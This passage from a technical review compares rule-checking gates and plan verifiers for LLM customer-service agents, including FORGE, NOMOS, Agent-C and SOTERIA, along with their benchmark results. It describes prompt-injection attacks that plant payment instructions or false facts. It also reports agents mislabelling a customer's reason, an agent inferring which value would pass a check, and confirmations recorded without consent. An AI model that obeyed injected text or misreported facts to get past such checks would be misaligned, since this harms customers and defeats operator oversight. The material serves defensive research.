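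In the AgentDojo results, stricter control over where values come from can reduce the number of tasks the agent completes. In all of the AgentDojo conditions discussed here, the software repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence. The 62.5% comes from rules that trace individual arguments, so an agent that has read a suspicious web page may still pay a recipient whom the user named. A coarser policy, taken from a system called FIDES, forbids any consequential call once the agent has read untrusted text. Under this policy, only 0.6% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 33.2% of its tasks. A third defence had a model choose in advance which tools the task needed. With this defence, the agent completed 73.4% of its tasks and 3.1% of attacks succeeded, so some operators may prefer it.

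AgentDojo also counts some attacks as successful when the agent attempts the forbidden calls, even if they are blocked. When Palumbo and colleagues left out attacks whose calls FORGE had blocked, the attack success rate fell from 0.9% to 0.2%. The remaining attacks needed no tool call because the agent only had to recommend the attacker's hotel in its reply.

The check itself took a median of less than one millisecond in the airline tests. The extra conversation after a block takes longer. In the email test, the average time per scenario rose from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds, depending on the policy.

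### One cancellation under each method

Suppose a customer booked an insured economy ticket 52 hours ago. She has not flown, and the airline has not cancelled the flight. She can therefore cancel only under her insurance, and whether she can do so depends on her reason. She writes "I'm too ill to fly", and the agent records the reason as "health" and proposes the cancellation.

Suppose another customer with the same kind of ticket writes "I've changed my mind", and the agent again records "health", perhaps out of sycophancy. The table assumes a gate that blocks the call when a missing value could change the answer.

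| Source of the reason | "I'm too ill to fly" | "I've changed my mind" |
|---|---|---|
| Model that reads the conversation | health: runs | other: blocks; or health, if the model copies the agent's word: **runs** |
| Direct database read | no value: blocks | no value: blocks |
| Store of tool results and customer messages | health, if the code recognizes "ill": runs | no covered reason: blocks |
| Graph, with a rule that reads only customer messages | health, if the rule recognizes "ill": runs | no covered reason: blocks |

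The database gate wrongly blocks the ill customer. An operator could avoid this by letting every insured customer cancel, but then the man who changed his mind could cancel too. The store and the graph do better because they can use the reason the customer gives instead of the agent's label. It is unclear how well NOMOS would do this, since Yu and colleagues have not published the code that evaluates their cancellation condition.

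FORGE's graph would not help if its rule accepted the agent's label. The label "health" has an edge from the customer's message whether the agent summarized the message correctly or made the reason up, because the model had the message in its input when it wrote the label.

Every method except the database read would also let a healthy customer cancel by claiming to be ill. To prevent this, the airline would have to ask for evidence, such as a doctor's note, and a person or a program would have to check it.

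### How often a model misreads the facts

Small error rates add up when a check needs several values. As an illustration, suppose a model reads each of the six cancellation facts correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that all six are right is

$$0.98^6 \approx 0.89$$

so about one check in nine would contain a wrong value. Real errors are probably not independent. A model that looks at the wrong reservation may get most of the values wrong at once.

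Many wrong values do no harm. For example, if an uninsured economy passenger changes her mind 52 hours after booking, misreading any one of the booking's age, the cabin or the airline's status could let her cancel. Misreading only the insurance or only the reason would not, because the rule needs both. At the same 2% error rate, the chance of wrongly approving her cancellation is at most about 6%. If code read the five stored facts from the database and the model supplied only the reason, the gate would block the cancellation whatever the reason.

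The 98% figure is invented. Winston and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4o misread a value. They report that 29% of the write calls their agent made with the gate on were still invalid, but they don't say how many of those came from misread facts rather than gaps in the encoding or other mistakes.

An audit by Yu and colleagues suggests that even a capable model can make mistakes on plain facts in a long conversation. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the conversations that led up to 160 write calls and had it judge whether each call followed the rules they had encoded. It returned 159 verdicts, and at least 30 were wrong about something that could be settled from the record. In four cases, for example, it decided that a booking made 23 hours earlier had missed the 24-hour window. This is not an extraction error rate, because the model also had to interpret rules and the sample contained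 a disproportionate number of violations.

### Consent, reasons and other facts that need interpretation

The airline policy requires the agent to list the details of a change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. A program can easily find the word "yes" in a customer's message, but it also has to determine what the customer agreed to.

In NOMOS, each confirmation authorizes one write call. If a customer says "yes" to changing two reservations, the gate allows the first change and blocks the second until she confirms again. FORGE's airline rules accept a confirmation from anywhere in the customer messages that led to the call and don't tie it to a reservation, so a "yes" to an extra bag could also authorize a later cancellation. Under FORGE's more precise retail rules, an earlier "yes" can carry over to a later call if the agent's proposal named the same order and matches the call's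 arguments.

Single-use confirmations can block legitimate actions. In one run that Yu and colleagues describe, a customer approved a booking, but the booking tool rejected the call because of a formatting error. The agent tried again without asking her. The failed attempt had used up her confirmation, so the gate blocked the second call, and the agent gave up and transferred her to a human. Yu and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that an agent that retries on its own can drift away from what the customer approved. A confirmation tied to the exact flights, passengers and price would guard against that drift without making her confirm the same booking twice. Hong and colleagues' hard-coded confirmation step is a step toward this, since software can show the customer the proposed call and record her answer.

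Simple code for interpreting language sometimes blocks legitimate calls and sometimes allows malicious ones. One NOMOS condition checks whether the user requested a change by looking for verbs such as "update" and "pay". When a user asked the agent to "add an event" to a calendar, the gate refused the legitimate call because "add" was not on the list. Another user asked the agent to send an email. The gate counted this as a request for some change and let through a calendar event that an attacker had asked for. In two other runs, the gate let the agent delete files numbered 1 and 2 on an attacker's orders because those digits also appeared in the user's request as list numbers.

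Reasons for cancelling are at least as hard to supply. If a customer writes "the road to the airport is flooded", even a program that understands the sentence perfectly may not be able to tell whether the policy counts this as a weather reason. The damage from a misread reason also depends on the rule that uses it. Palumbo and colleagues had a model translate the airline policy into Datalog five times and ran each translation five times on each of three tasks. Eight of the 75 runs failed, seven of them on one task, where the code that looks for cancellation reasons did not recognize the customer's phrasing. The faulty translations required a covered reason for every cancellation. The hand-written policy also failed to recognize the phrasing, but it passed all its runs because it requires a reason only when the customer is cancelling on the basis of insurance.

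A rule can also rely on a language model to interpret text. Palumbo and colleagues did this for a personal assistant that shares a man's schedule with his manager but must not reveal why he is busy. The assistant's first reply mentioned doctor's appointments and a failed client pitch. The checking model found these reasons, FORGE blocked the reply, and the next version gave only the times. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that clever wording could get past such a check and call its error rate under attack an open problem.

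### Facts that go out of date

A fact can be true when the gate checks it and false when the tool runs. Suppose the agent looks up a reservation at 11:55, the customer's flight leaves at noon, and the agent cancels the ticket at 12:05. If the gate still uses the flight status from 11:55, it will approve cancelling a ticket that is already in use.

NOMOS and FORGE can both have this problem, since they take facts from earlier tool results. FORGE waits for its graph to include the latest messages and results before it decides. But the graph records only the agent's run, so it doesn't include changes that an outside system has made to the reservation since the agent last looked. FORGE's rules also have no built-in notion of time, so a rule's author has to compare timestamps explicitly to reject old results.

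Reading the database at the moment of the call leaves less time for the record to change, but another program may still change it between the check and the write. The standard remedy in database software is to put the check and the write into one transaction, or to make the write fail if the record has changed since the check. Either approach requires changes to the tool as well as the gate. The airline benchmark is poorly suited to measuring this problem because its clock is fixed at 15:00, so no booking can pass the 24-hour mark during a conversation.

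Newer facts aren't always the right ones. Suppose a user asks the agent to delete the largest file in a folder. FORGE identifies that file from the folder listing and allows only its deletion. After the deletion, a new listing would show another file as the largest, so an agent that checked again could delete that one too, and so on through the folder. Palumbo and colleagues therefore added a rule that blocks a deletion if any listing the agent has read shows a different file as the largest.

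### False facts in injected text

An attacker who can insert text into the agent's input can also try to supply the facts that the check needs. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the bill file contains an instruction to send money to the attacker's account. Yu and colleagues wrote a version of these attacks with added claims that the account holder approved the payment and that the recipient is known, which are the facts their rules check. Without a gate, 50 of 144 such attacks succeeded. With NOMOS, the agent still attempted the attacker's call in 61 of the 144 runs, and the gate refused it every time. The added claims had no effect because the gate accepts facts only from structured fields and the user's messages, not from text inside a file.

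A model that extracts values from the whole conversation is probably easier to deceive, because its input may include false statements. Winston and colleagues tested their gate on ordinary customer-service tasks, so their results don't show how well it would resist deception.

Trusting only certain sources has limits. In 7 of the 144 runs, the agent made a payment that the attacker had asked for, but sent it to someone the user had paid before, so the gate allowed it. An attacker might also plant a false fact in a trusted field, for example by sending the user a small sum. The attacker's account then appears in the transaction history, and a carelessly written rule will treat it as known. Yu and colleagues could not test this because AgentDojo's attackers can only edit text in existing records. They suggest that policy authors qualify such rules, for example by considering the direction and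 age of a transaction.

Even the label "user" needs checking. Palumbo and colleagues warn that other agents and wrapper software sometimes send messages under the same label, so a rule that relies on it could accept another program's message as the customer's consent.

### A guarantee for values that a model produces

An operator can check a cabin class stored in a database by inspecting the record and the code that reads it. Nobody yet has a comparable way to prove that a language model correctly decided whether a customer consented or whether her reason counts as weather-related. Testing can estimate how often the model is wrong in typical conversations, but an attacker will look for unusual ones.

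FORGE currently reduces each such judgment to true or false before the rules run, which discards the model's uncertainty. Palumbo and colleagues propose rules that carry this uncertainty through to the decision. The result would still be a probability, only as good as the model's estimate of its own reliability.

An operator can already handle some doubtful cases with the "must" query. If the model can't determine whether the reason is "weather" or "other", the gate can pass the solver the constraint that it is one of the two, and the call will run only if the policy permits it in both cases. This doesn't help when the model confidently gives the wrong reason.

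## Checking each call, the call as it is written, or the whole plan

Even with a correct encoding and true facts, what a check can prevent depends on when it runs. A later check can use more facts, but by then more of the agent's actions have taken effect.

| When the check runs | What it can use | What it can prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a call, using current data | the call and stored records | a forbidden call | very little time |
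| Before a call, using the trace | also all earlier calls and results | a call made too early | a complete trace |
| While the model writes the call | the same | the same, with a quicker retry | access to the model's probabilities |
| Before the first call | every path through a proposed plan | dead ends, forgotten duties | writing and verifying a plan |
| At the end of the task | the whole trace | an unnoticed omission | it may come too late |

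### Single calls and dead ends

The simplest gates examine one call at a time. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for writing such checks. Each rule names a triggering event, the conditions to test and a response. For example, one rule asks the user to confirm a money transfer if the recipient is not a verified family member. A rule can also stop the action, have the model reconsider it, or run a fixed action. The checks take milliseconds, and in tests on agents that run code, they stopped over 90% of the unsafe executions.

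Checking one call at a time can't show whether that call leads to a dead end. Suppose a customer with a business-class ticket asks the agent to cancel it and book her on a later flight, paying with two travel certificates. Business-class tickets qualify for cancellation, so the check allows the agent to cancel. The agent then proposes the new booking, and the check blocks it because the airline accepts only one certificate per booking. Both decisions are correct, but the customer has lost her seat and may not be able to afford another.

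The policy's author could add a rule that the agent must pay for a new flight before cancelling the old one, but would have to think of each such combination in advance. The gate can't detect them, because when it checks the cancellation, the agent has not yet proposed the booking.

### Rules about the order of calls

A rule such as "look up the reservation before cancelling it" requires a trace. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write these rules in a form of linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. One of their formulas is

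$$\mathsf{G}(\text{search} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\text{cite})$$

The operator G means "at every point in the trace", and F means "at this point or a later one". The formula therefore requires a citation after every search. The trace "search, read, cite" satisfies it, but "search, cite, search" does not, because no citation follows the second search. The language also has variables, so a rule can require the agent to close every file it opened, whatever the files are called.

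Before each call, the AgentLTL software adds the proposed call to the trace so far and tests the rules on the result. It can enforce "look up before cancelling" this way, because once the agent cancels without a lookup, no later call can repair the violation. It leaves rules like the citation rule for a final check when the run ends, because until then an agent that has searched may still cite something.

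To test enforcement, Elkoussy and Perez built 12 kinds of procedure at five levels of difficulty, requiring between 2 and 50 tool calls. The tools have names such as `tool_a` and do simple arithmetic, so prior knowledge isn't enough to complete a procedure. Seven models each did 360 runs under each of three conditions. In the baseline, the software scored the finished trace without intervening. Under "block-and-warn", it blocked a violating call with a warning, but let it through if the model repeated it unchanged. Under "soft-block", it ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule. The scores below are the weighted share of rules that the trace satisfied, averaged over runs.

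| Model | Baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn helped five of the seven models. Three models scored lower with soft-block than with no enforcement, because a run that ends early never reaches the steps that later rules require. Neither condition guarantees compliance, since block-and-warn lets a blocked call through if the model repeats it, and neither can make a model take a required step that it omits.

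Every model did worst on the order of calls. In the baseline, the models passed between 11% and 69% of the checks on the overall sequence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed only 15% but still gave the right answer in 94% of its runs, so its final answers gave almost no indication of whether it had followed the procedure. Some of these violations may be harmless, such as running steps in parallel when the procedure lists them in sequence. Order rarely matters with arithmetic tools, but calling a cancellation tool out of order can leave a customer without a ticket.

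The same score can serve as a training signal. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 300 simplified examples with a reward that was half compliance, a quarter correctness and a quarter closeness to a reference trace. On the full benchmark, its compliance rose from 0.562 to 0.775 and its correct answers from 13.4% to 57.2%. It also made about 9 tool calls per run instead of 50. Such training could reduce how often a gate has to intervene, but a model with a compliance score of 0.775 still needs the gate.

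Blocking a call partway through a procedure has its own risk. If an agent has taken a customer's payment for a flight and the gate then blocks the booking, the customer has paid but has no seat. Elkoussy and Perez point out that the right response might be to undo the earlier step or bring in a person, but they tested neither.

### Checking while the model writes the call

A gate usually receives a finished call, so after a block the model has to start again. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, move the check into the process by which the model writes. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software that controls this process can delete the last few tokens and have the model choose differently. The system that Kamath and colleagues built,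 Agent-C, uses this as follows:

1. The model writes the name of a tool.
2. It writes the arguments one at a time. Ordinary code checks that each has the right type, such as a number or a string. If not, the code deletes that argument and the model writes it again.
3. When the call is complete, Agent-C reads any stored data that the rules mention, such as who owns an order.
4. Agent-C adds the call to the trace and uses Z3 to determine whether the trace could still satisfy every rule.
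5. If Z3 returns "satisfiable", the call runs. Otherwise Agent-C deletes the call, back to and including the tool's name, and the model tries again.

The solver therefore checks the policy only once the call is complete, as an ordinary gate would. But a retry starts from where the call began instead of from a new prompt. An "unknown" result also triggers a retry, so a solver timeout doesn't let a call through.

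In one of the retail tests, a customer named Sofia Li wants to return a camera and gives her order number. An agent guarded by DynaGuard, a language model that judges compliance with written policies, looked up the order and disclosed its details without establishing who she was. Agent-C's rule allows the lookup only if an earlier call has identified a user by email and that user owns the order. The first condition is checked against the trace and the second against the order database.

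Step 4 is a "can" query about the future. The solver may fill in any later calls, and it returns "satisfiable" if some continuation would satisfy the rules. This lets an agent open a file even though the rules require it to close the file later. But the query doesn't account for what the tools will actually return or what the agent will choose to do, so the continuation the solver finds may never happen.

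#### Access to the model, and results

To delete and rewrite part of a call, Agent-C needs the probabilities of all possible next tokens. These are available to anyone who runs an open-weight model, but commercial providers don't offer them for models such as Claude and GPT-5. Agent-C can still enforce the rules with those models, but it has to discard the whole call and send the entire prompt again, which makes retries more expensive.

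Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods using Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. On the airline tasks, prompting again increased the average input from 3,885 to 6,522 tokens per request and more than doubled the output. The share of airline tasks completed within the rules fell from 39.3% to 36.7%, and the share of retail tasks fell from 42.1% to 36.5%.

The main tests used the original τ-bench, with 50 airline and 115 retail tasks. Every run with Agent-C followed the encoded rules. The table shows how often agents followed the rules without Agent-C, and how often they completed the task within the rules with and without it.

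| Model and domain | Followed the rules, no guard | Completed within the rules, no guard | Completed within the rules, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |

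The open-weight model roughly doubled its score, while the stronger models gained between 1.5 and 5 percentage points. Qwen3-32B completed slightly more airline tasks (38.7%) with rules written in AgentSpec's language than with Agent-C, though 21% of the runs with AgentSpec rules broke a rule. Qwen3-32B also took longer with Agent-C, at 480 seconds per ordinary task compared with 333 seconds with no guard.

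The benefit was clearer when the simulated customers were malicious. In one of 17 such retail scenarios, a customer demanded a PayPal refund for an order she had paid for by credit card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue the refund, although the policy in its prompt forbade this. Across all 17 scenarios, the model completed the harmful task 29% of the time without Agent-C and never with it.

The rule about confirmation deserves less trust than the others. Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool, `action_confirmed`, that records the customer's approval in the trace. The agent can satisfy the rule by calling this tool even when the customer has not agreed, so the perfect score shows only that the agent recorded approvals.

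### Verifying a whole plan

None of the checks so far can reliably warn an agent about the lost seat in the example above, because the agent proposes its calls one by one. If it first writes down all the calls it intends to make, software can check the plan for problems before any of them runs. LLM+P and VeriPlan are precedents. According to He and colleagues, LLM+P has a language model hand a problem to a classical planning program, and VeriPlan checks a model's schedule against temporal rules, but VeriPlan's schedules are fixed lists of steps with no branches.

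A customer-service plan needs branches because the agent doesn't know how old a booking is until it looks. SOTERIA, the system from He and colleagues, therefore represents a plan as states joined by transitions. Each transition can make a tool call, and the agent may take the transition only if its guard, a condition on the data collected so far, holds. Here is their example of a cancellation plan, in simplified notation, for a policy with two rules: the booking must be at most 24 hours old, and the agent must first verify that the customer has flown no part of the trip.

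```
LOOKUP:       resv = Get-Resv(rid)              -> CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE:    hrs = Hours-Diff(resv.ts, now)    -> CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES:  if hrs <= 24                      -> DO_CANCEL
              else                              -> NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL:    Cancel-Resv(rid, reason)          -> DONE
```

`DONE` and `NOT_PERMITTED` are terminal states, where the plan stops. A language model writes the plan, and SOTERIA translates it into conditions for the Dafny program verifier to prove.

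#### The symbolic state

At this stage `hrs` has no value, because no tool has run. The verifier instead works out, for each state, what must be true whenever the plan reaches it. This description is the symbolic state, written Σ. It begins with the plan's inputs, and each transition adds its guard and whatever the tool's contract guarantees about the result. For the state that cancels the reservation,

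$$\Sigma(\text{DO\_CANCEL}) = Q_{\text{Get-Resv}} \wedge Q_{\text{Hours-Diff}} \wedge (\text{hrs} \le 24)$$

where *Q* stands for the guarantee in a tool's contract. If two branches lead to the same state, the verifier joins their descriptions with "or".

#### The three proof obligations

The verifier has to prove that every tool call meets its tool's precondition, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path obeys the policy.

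For tool preconditions, it proves for each call to a tool *a* with arguments *v* that

$$\Sigma(s) \wedge g \Rightarrow P_a(v)$$

where *g* is the guard on the transition and $P_a$ is what the tool requires of its inputs. If a payment tool requires a positive amount and the plan might pass it zero, the proof fails.

Progress has two parts. The symbolic state of each non-terminal state must be satisfiable, since otherwise no run could ever reach that state. And wherever the plan branches, at least one guard must be true:

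$$\Sigma(s) \Rightarrow (g_1 \vee \dots \vee g_n)$$

The example plan passes because its two guards cover bookings at most 24 hours old and bookings older than that. If the model had written `hrs < 24` and `hrs > 24` instead, the agent would have no permitted step for a booking exactly 24 hours old, and the verifier would reject the plan.

To prove policy compliance, the verifier also needs the history of each path. It keeps an imaginary log for each tool that a rule mentions, recording when each call happens, its arguments and its result. For rules about where a value came from, such as the one on refund amounts, it also tracks which tool results contributed to each variable. At every terminal state, the verifier must prove that the logs satisfy every policy rule.

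The cancellation plan fails here. On the path to `DONE`, the log for `Cancel-Resv` has one entry, so the rule requires an earlier entry in the log for `No-Flown` with the same reservation and the result "true". That log is empty because the plan never calls `No-Flown`. Dafny reports the failed proof, and SOTERIA tells the model which rule the plan broke. The model can then add a state that calls `No-Flown` before the cancellation, but it must also add a guard that allows the cancellation only if the result is "true". Without the guard, the proof fails again because the result could be "false".

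A gate enforcing the same rule would also block cancellation of the half-used ticket, but only when the agent attempted it. Plan verification finds the omission before the first lookup, when there is nothing to undo.

#### What happens after the proof

The model gets up to eight retries to produce a plan that passes. If no plan passes, SOTERIA uses the one for which it could prove the most. The plan normally only guides the agent, which is a language model and may depart from it. A runtime monitor therefore checks each proposed call against the contracts and the trace, and blocks violations. The monitor uses ordinary code instead of a solver.

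SOTERIA also has a strict mode, which permits only calls that a fully verified plan allows at that point. This holds the agent to the verified plan but causes false blocks. Suppose a customer asks the agent to cancel one reservation and give some details of another. If the agent looks up the second reservation just before cancelling the first, strict mode blocks the lookup, although it is harmless and no rule forbids it.

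Some steps need judgment, such as choosing suitable flights from a list. A plan can leave such a step to a language model and state a condition the answer must meet, for example that every chosen flight has enough seats. The verifier assumes the answer will meet this condition, and SOTERIA tests whether it does when the step runs.

### Duties to act later

SOTERIA's encoding of Toolathlon, the benchmark of office and file-handling tasks, includes a rule that after writing a file, the agent must read it back to confirm the result. A gate can't enforce this rule when the agent writes the file, because the read has to come afterwards and requiring it first would block every write. After the write, the agent breaks the rule by not reading the file, so there is no call for the gate to block.

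With a plan, the verifier can prove that every path containing a write also contains a later read of the same file. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, do this for an agent that handles security alerts. Their system checks a plan with a model checker, a program that explores every path through a finite set of states. One rule is

$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{create\_ticket} \Rightarrow \mathbf{AF}(\text{resolve} \vee \text{escalate}))$$

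AG means "at every point on every path", and AF means "eventually, on every path". The rule requires the agent to resolve every ticket it opens or escalate it to the response team.

Nikolaou and colleagues wrote one safe plan and seven unsafe variants, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven. A simplified version of CaMeL, the system that CaMeLoT extends, checks each call separately and caught only one, in which the agent blocked a network address that came from untrusted text. The researchers chose the rules to be beyond what CaMeL can express, so the comparison shows what kind of error a check on single calls misses, but not how often agents make it. They also had Claude Haiku 4.5 write plans for four requests designed to mislead it, and CaMeLoT caught all four bad plans, including one that left a ticket open for the day shift.

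A proof about a plan doesn't ensure that the agent carries out the plan. The agent may stop early, or a tool may fail. SOTERIA therefore checks outstanding duties again at the end of the task, as does Agent-C. When the model stops making calls, Agent-C's solver tests whether the trace may end there, and Agent-C ends the session with an error if a duty is outstanding. The error reveals the problem but doesn't perform the duty, so a ticket that should have been closed stays open. AgentSpec rules can trigger at the end of a task and run a fixed action, so a rule could perform a simple duty itself. An operator could also build the duty into the tool, for example by having the writing tool return the contents of the saved file.

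An end-of-task check is too late to enforce a deadline that can pass before the task ends. For example, if an agent must notify a customer within ten minutes of a cancellation and the conversation lasts an hour, the operator needs a timer.

### What verified plans achieved

He and colleagues tested SOTERIA with four models on 207 tasks: 50 from the airline domain, 114 from retail and 43 from Toolathlon. They compared it with no guardrail, AgentSpec, a language model that judges each call (NeMo Guardrails), and a monitor called Agent Behavioral Contracts. The table shows the share of tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule, first for the best of these alternatives and then for SOTERIA.

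| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

SOTERIA had no violations in any of these tests, while each alternative avoided violations in at most 93% of tasks. The tests judged violations by the same formulas that SOTERIA's monitor enforces.

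The largest gain was for Opus on retail, and it came mainly from the agent completing tasks it would otherwise have handed off. Without a plan, Opus often looked up everything it needed and then transferred the customer to a human. It made the expected write call in only 57% of the tasks that required one, compared with 100% when it had a plan that named the call.

The Toolathlon gains came instead from fewer rule violations. Without a guardrail, Opus completed 30.2% of the tasks but broke a rule in more than half of those runs, which therefore counted as failures. With SOTERIA it completed only 18.6%, all within the rules. Haiku's completions also fell, from 16.3% to 9.3%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the rules matter. An operator would probably accept fewer completed tasks to stop an agent from deleting data, but perhaps not to make it list a directory before writing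 a file.

The airline gains also vary with the number of planning retries allowed. In five further rounds using GPT-5.4-mini and three retries instead of eight, SOTERIA averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping uncertainty ranges.

#### Which part did the work

He and colleagues added SOTERIA's components one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: success | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations |
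|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| With verification | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| With sub-plans as well | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| With the runtime monitor as well | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Verification alone prevented surprisingly few violations, only three for each model, probably because the proof applies to the plan while the violations come from the agent. The monitor, which checks what the agent proposes, reduced violations to zero.

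For Gemini, the monitor's effect on success also comes from how success was scored. The agent completed 62% of the tasks both before and after He and colleagues added the monitor, but without it the agent broke a rule in many of them. They did not test the monitor without a plan, so the experiment doesn't show how much a verified plan adds to a good monitor. AgentSpec is the closest comparison because it used a translation of the same rules, but its runs with GPT-5.4-mini still had eight violations, so it was a less strict monitor.

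Sub-plans made verification much easier. A sub-plan handles one standard procedure, such as a cancellation, and has a contract like a tool's. SOTERIA verifies the sub-plan once, and larger plans can then use it as a single step whose internals the verifier ignores. With sub-plans, GPT-5.4-mini produced a verified plan in 65 of 68 planning turns, compared with 38 of 60 without them. About half of the plans passed on the first attempt, up from less than a quarter. The remaining failures were mostly syntax errors.

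### Costs, loops and other limits

SOTERIA writes a new plan after every customer message, which makes conversations expensive. An airline task with Opus cost $0.80 on average, against $0.32 without a guardrail, and with GPT-5.4-mini the cost rose from $0.03 to $0.125. Planning typically took half a second to three seconds per turn, depending on the model, and occasionally about eight. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and SOTERIA reduced their cost with Opus from $0.97 to $0.43. Part of that saving may come from the agent doing less. With Gemini, the model for which He and colleagues give counts, the agent wrote 62 files with SOTERIA and 281 without it.

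The proofs also assume that each tool's contract describes the tool correctly. For example, the contract for `No-Flown` might guarantee that "true" means no flight has departed, while the tool reads a table that the airline updates only overnight. The verifier would then approve a plan that cancels a ticket used that morning. SOTERIA checks each tool's result against its contract and aborts the run if they disagree, but this catches only errors that show up in the result, and for a write call the check happens after the data has changed.

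SOTERIA's plans can't contain loops, because the verifier has to process the states in order and finish. The plan language has a command that applies one action to every item in a list, which covers requests such as cancelling three reservations, but the language can't express "keep searching until a seat becomes available".

CaMeLoT accepts loops by treating the number of repetitions as unknown. At each pass, the model checker considers both another repetition and an exit, so it catches a violation that appears only on the fifth pass, but it also considers runs that could never happen. For example, if a plan resolves its tickets inside a loop, the checker includes the case where the loop runs zero times and the tickets stay open. It may then reject the plan even when the list always has an entry. Nikolaou and colleagues accept such false blocks to avoid missing violations.

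Checking the plan also can't settle rules that depend on data the agent hasn't fetched yet. CaMeL has 28 rules for tools with side effects in AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against hidden instructions. CaMeLoT could fully check 22 of them from the plan alone. The other six depend on details such as who can read a shared file when the agent sends it, so CaMeL still has to check them at each call.

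*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, makes the stronger claim that static analysis works only for finite workflows specified in advance, not for plans that an agent generates as it goes. SOTERIA and CaMeLoT are partial counterexamples because both verify plans that a model has just written, but each plan has to be complete before its first call. An agent investigating an unfamiliar fault, for example, may not know its second step until it has the result of the first. In that case, a verifier can examine at most a plan for the next few calls in advance.

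## Replanning after a block, and variation between runs

A gate can stop a forbidden call, but it can't supply an alternative. The model that proposed the call has to find another way to help the customer or explain why it can't. Its next step depends partly on the information in the refusal.

### What the agent receives

The software returns the refusal in place of the tool's result, so the model reads it like any other output. Suppose a customer asks to cancel an uninsured economy ticket 52 hours after booking. Winston and colleagues' gate returns an unsatisfiable core, made up of the cancellation rule and the values that conflict with it. NOMOS, the gate from Yu and colleagues, returns the rule's name and the policy sentence behind it, which lists the conditions for cancelling but doesn't indicate which facts failed to meet them.

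The core is more specific, but a minimal core describes only one conflict even when there are several. Suppose the customer has also flown the outbound leg. That fact alone contradicts the rule, and so does the combination of the booking's age, the cabin, the lack of insurance and the airline's status. If the core contains only the combination, the agent may use its next attempt to address the age and the cabin, and then be blocked again because of the flown leg.

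A core can also show the agent how to get past the check. If an insured customer has changed her mind, the core will contain `reason = other`, and an agent trying to complete her request could infer that "health" would have passed. In Winston and colleagues' design, a second model extracts the facts partly from arguments the agent writes in the tool call, so if the agent changed the reason, the false one could reach the solver. They don't report whether this happened.

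He and colleagues also give the agent something to do next. In SOTERIA, their system for verifying plans, the agent works from a worklist, a flowchart of the steps that remain in its plan. Suppose the airline's only conditions are that the customer has not flown and that she booked within the last 24 hours. Once the agent has confirmed that she has not flown, the worklist might look like this:

```
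Hours-Diff(time booked, now)
   hrs <= 24  ->  Cancel-Resv
   hrs > 24   ->  stop: cancellation not permitted
```

If the tool returns 26 hours, the software removes the cancellation branch, and the only step left is to decline. After a block, the agent can look through the worklist for another permitted step. If there is none, the model has to reason for itself, with the plan and the cause of the block in its input. When the verifier could not prove that the plan obeys a rule, the software adds a warning about that rule.

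SOTERIA's refusals also name the missing step. In one worked example, the agent tries to cancel a reservation without checking for flown segments, and the refusal ends with "Call No-Flown first." The agent makes that call, the result is "true", and its second attempt to cancel succeeds. An agent can repair this kind of block by itself, but no further call will make the cancellation permissible for the traveller with the uninsured ticket. Given a core or a policy sentence, the model has to work out which kind of block it has met, whereas the worklist shows that the only remaining branch is a refusal.

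It is hard to tell how much the form of the feedback matters, because Winston et al., Yu et al. and He et al. each tested their own form with different agents. Reddy et al. used simple Python gates that return a short reason with each block. They note that some of the recovery they measured may come from the reason rather than the block, and they did not test blocks without a reason.

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) come closest to a comparison in *POLICYGUIDE*. They turn a policy into a graph of required steps. After each customer message, a separate language model tracks each request's progress through the graph and tells the agent the first uncompleted step. They also tested giving the second model only the policy text, and putting the graph in the agent's own prompt with no second model. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 succeeded in all four runs of a task.

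| Help given to the agent | Telecom (40 tasks) | Airline (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 46.0% |
| Graph in the agent's own prompt | 32.5% | 48.0% |
| Second model with the policy text | 35.0% | 52.0% |
| Second model with the graph | 67.5% | 62.0% |

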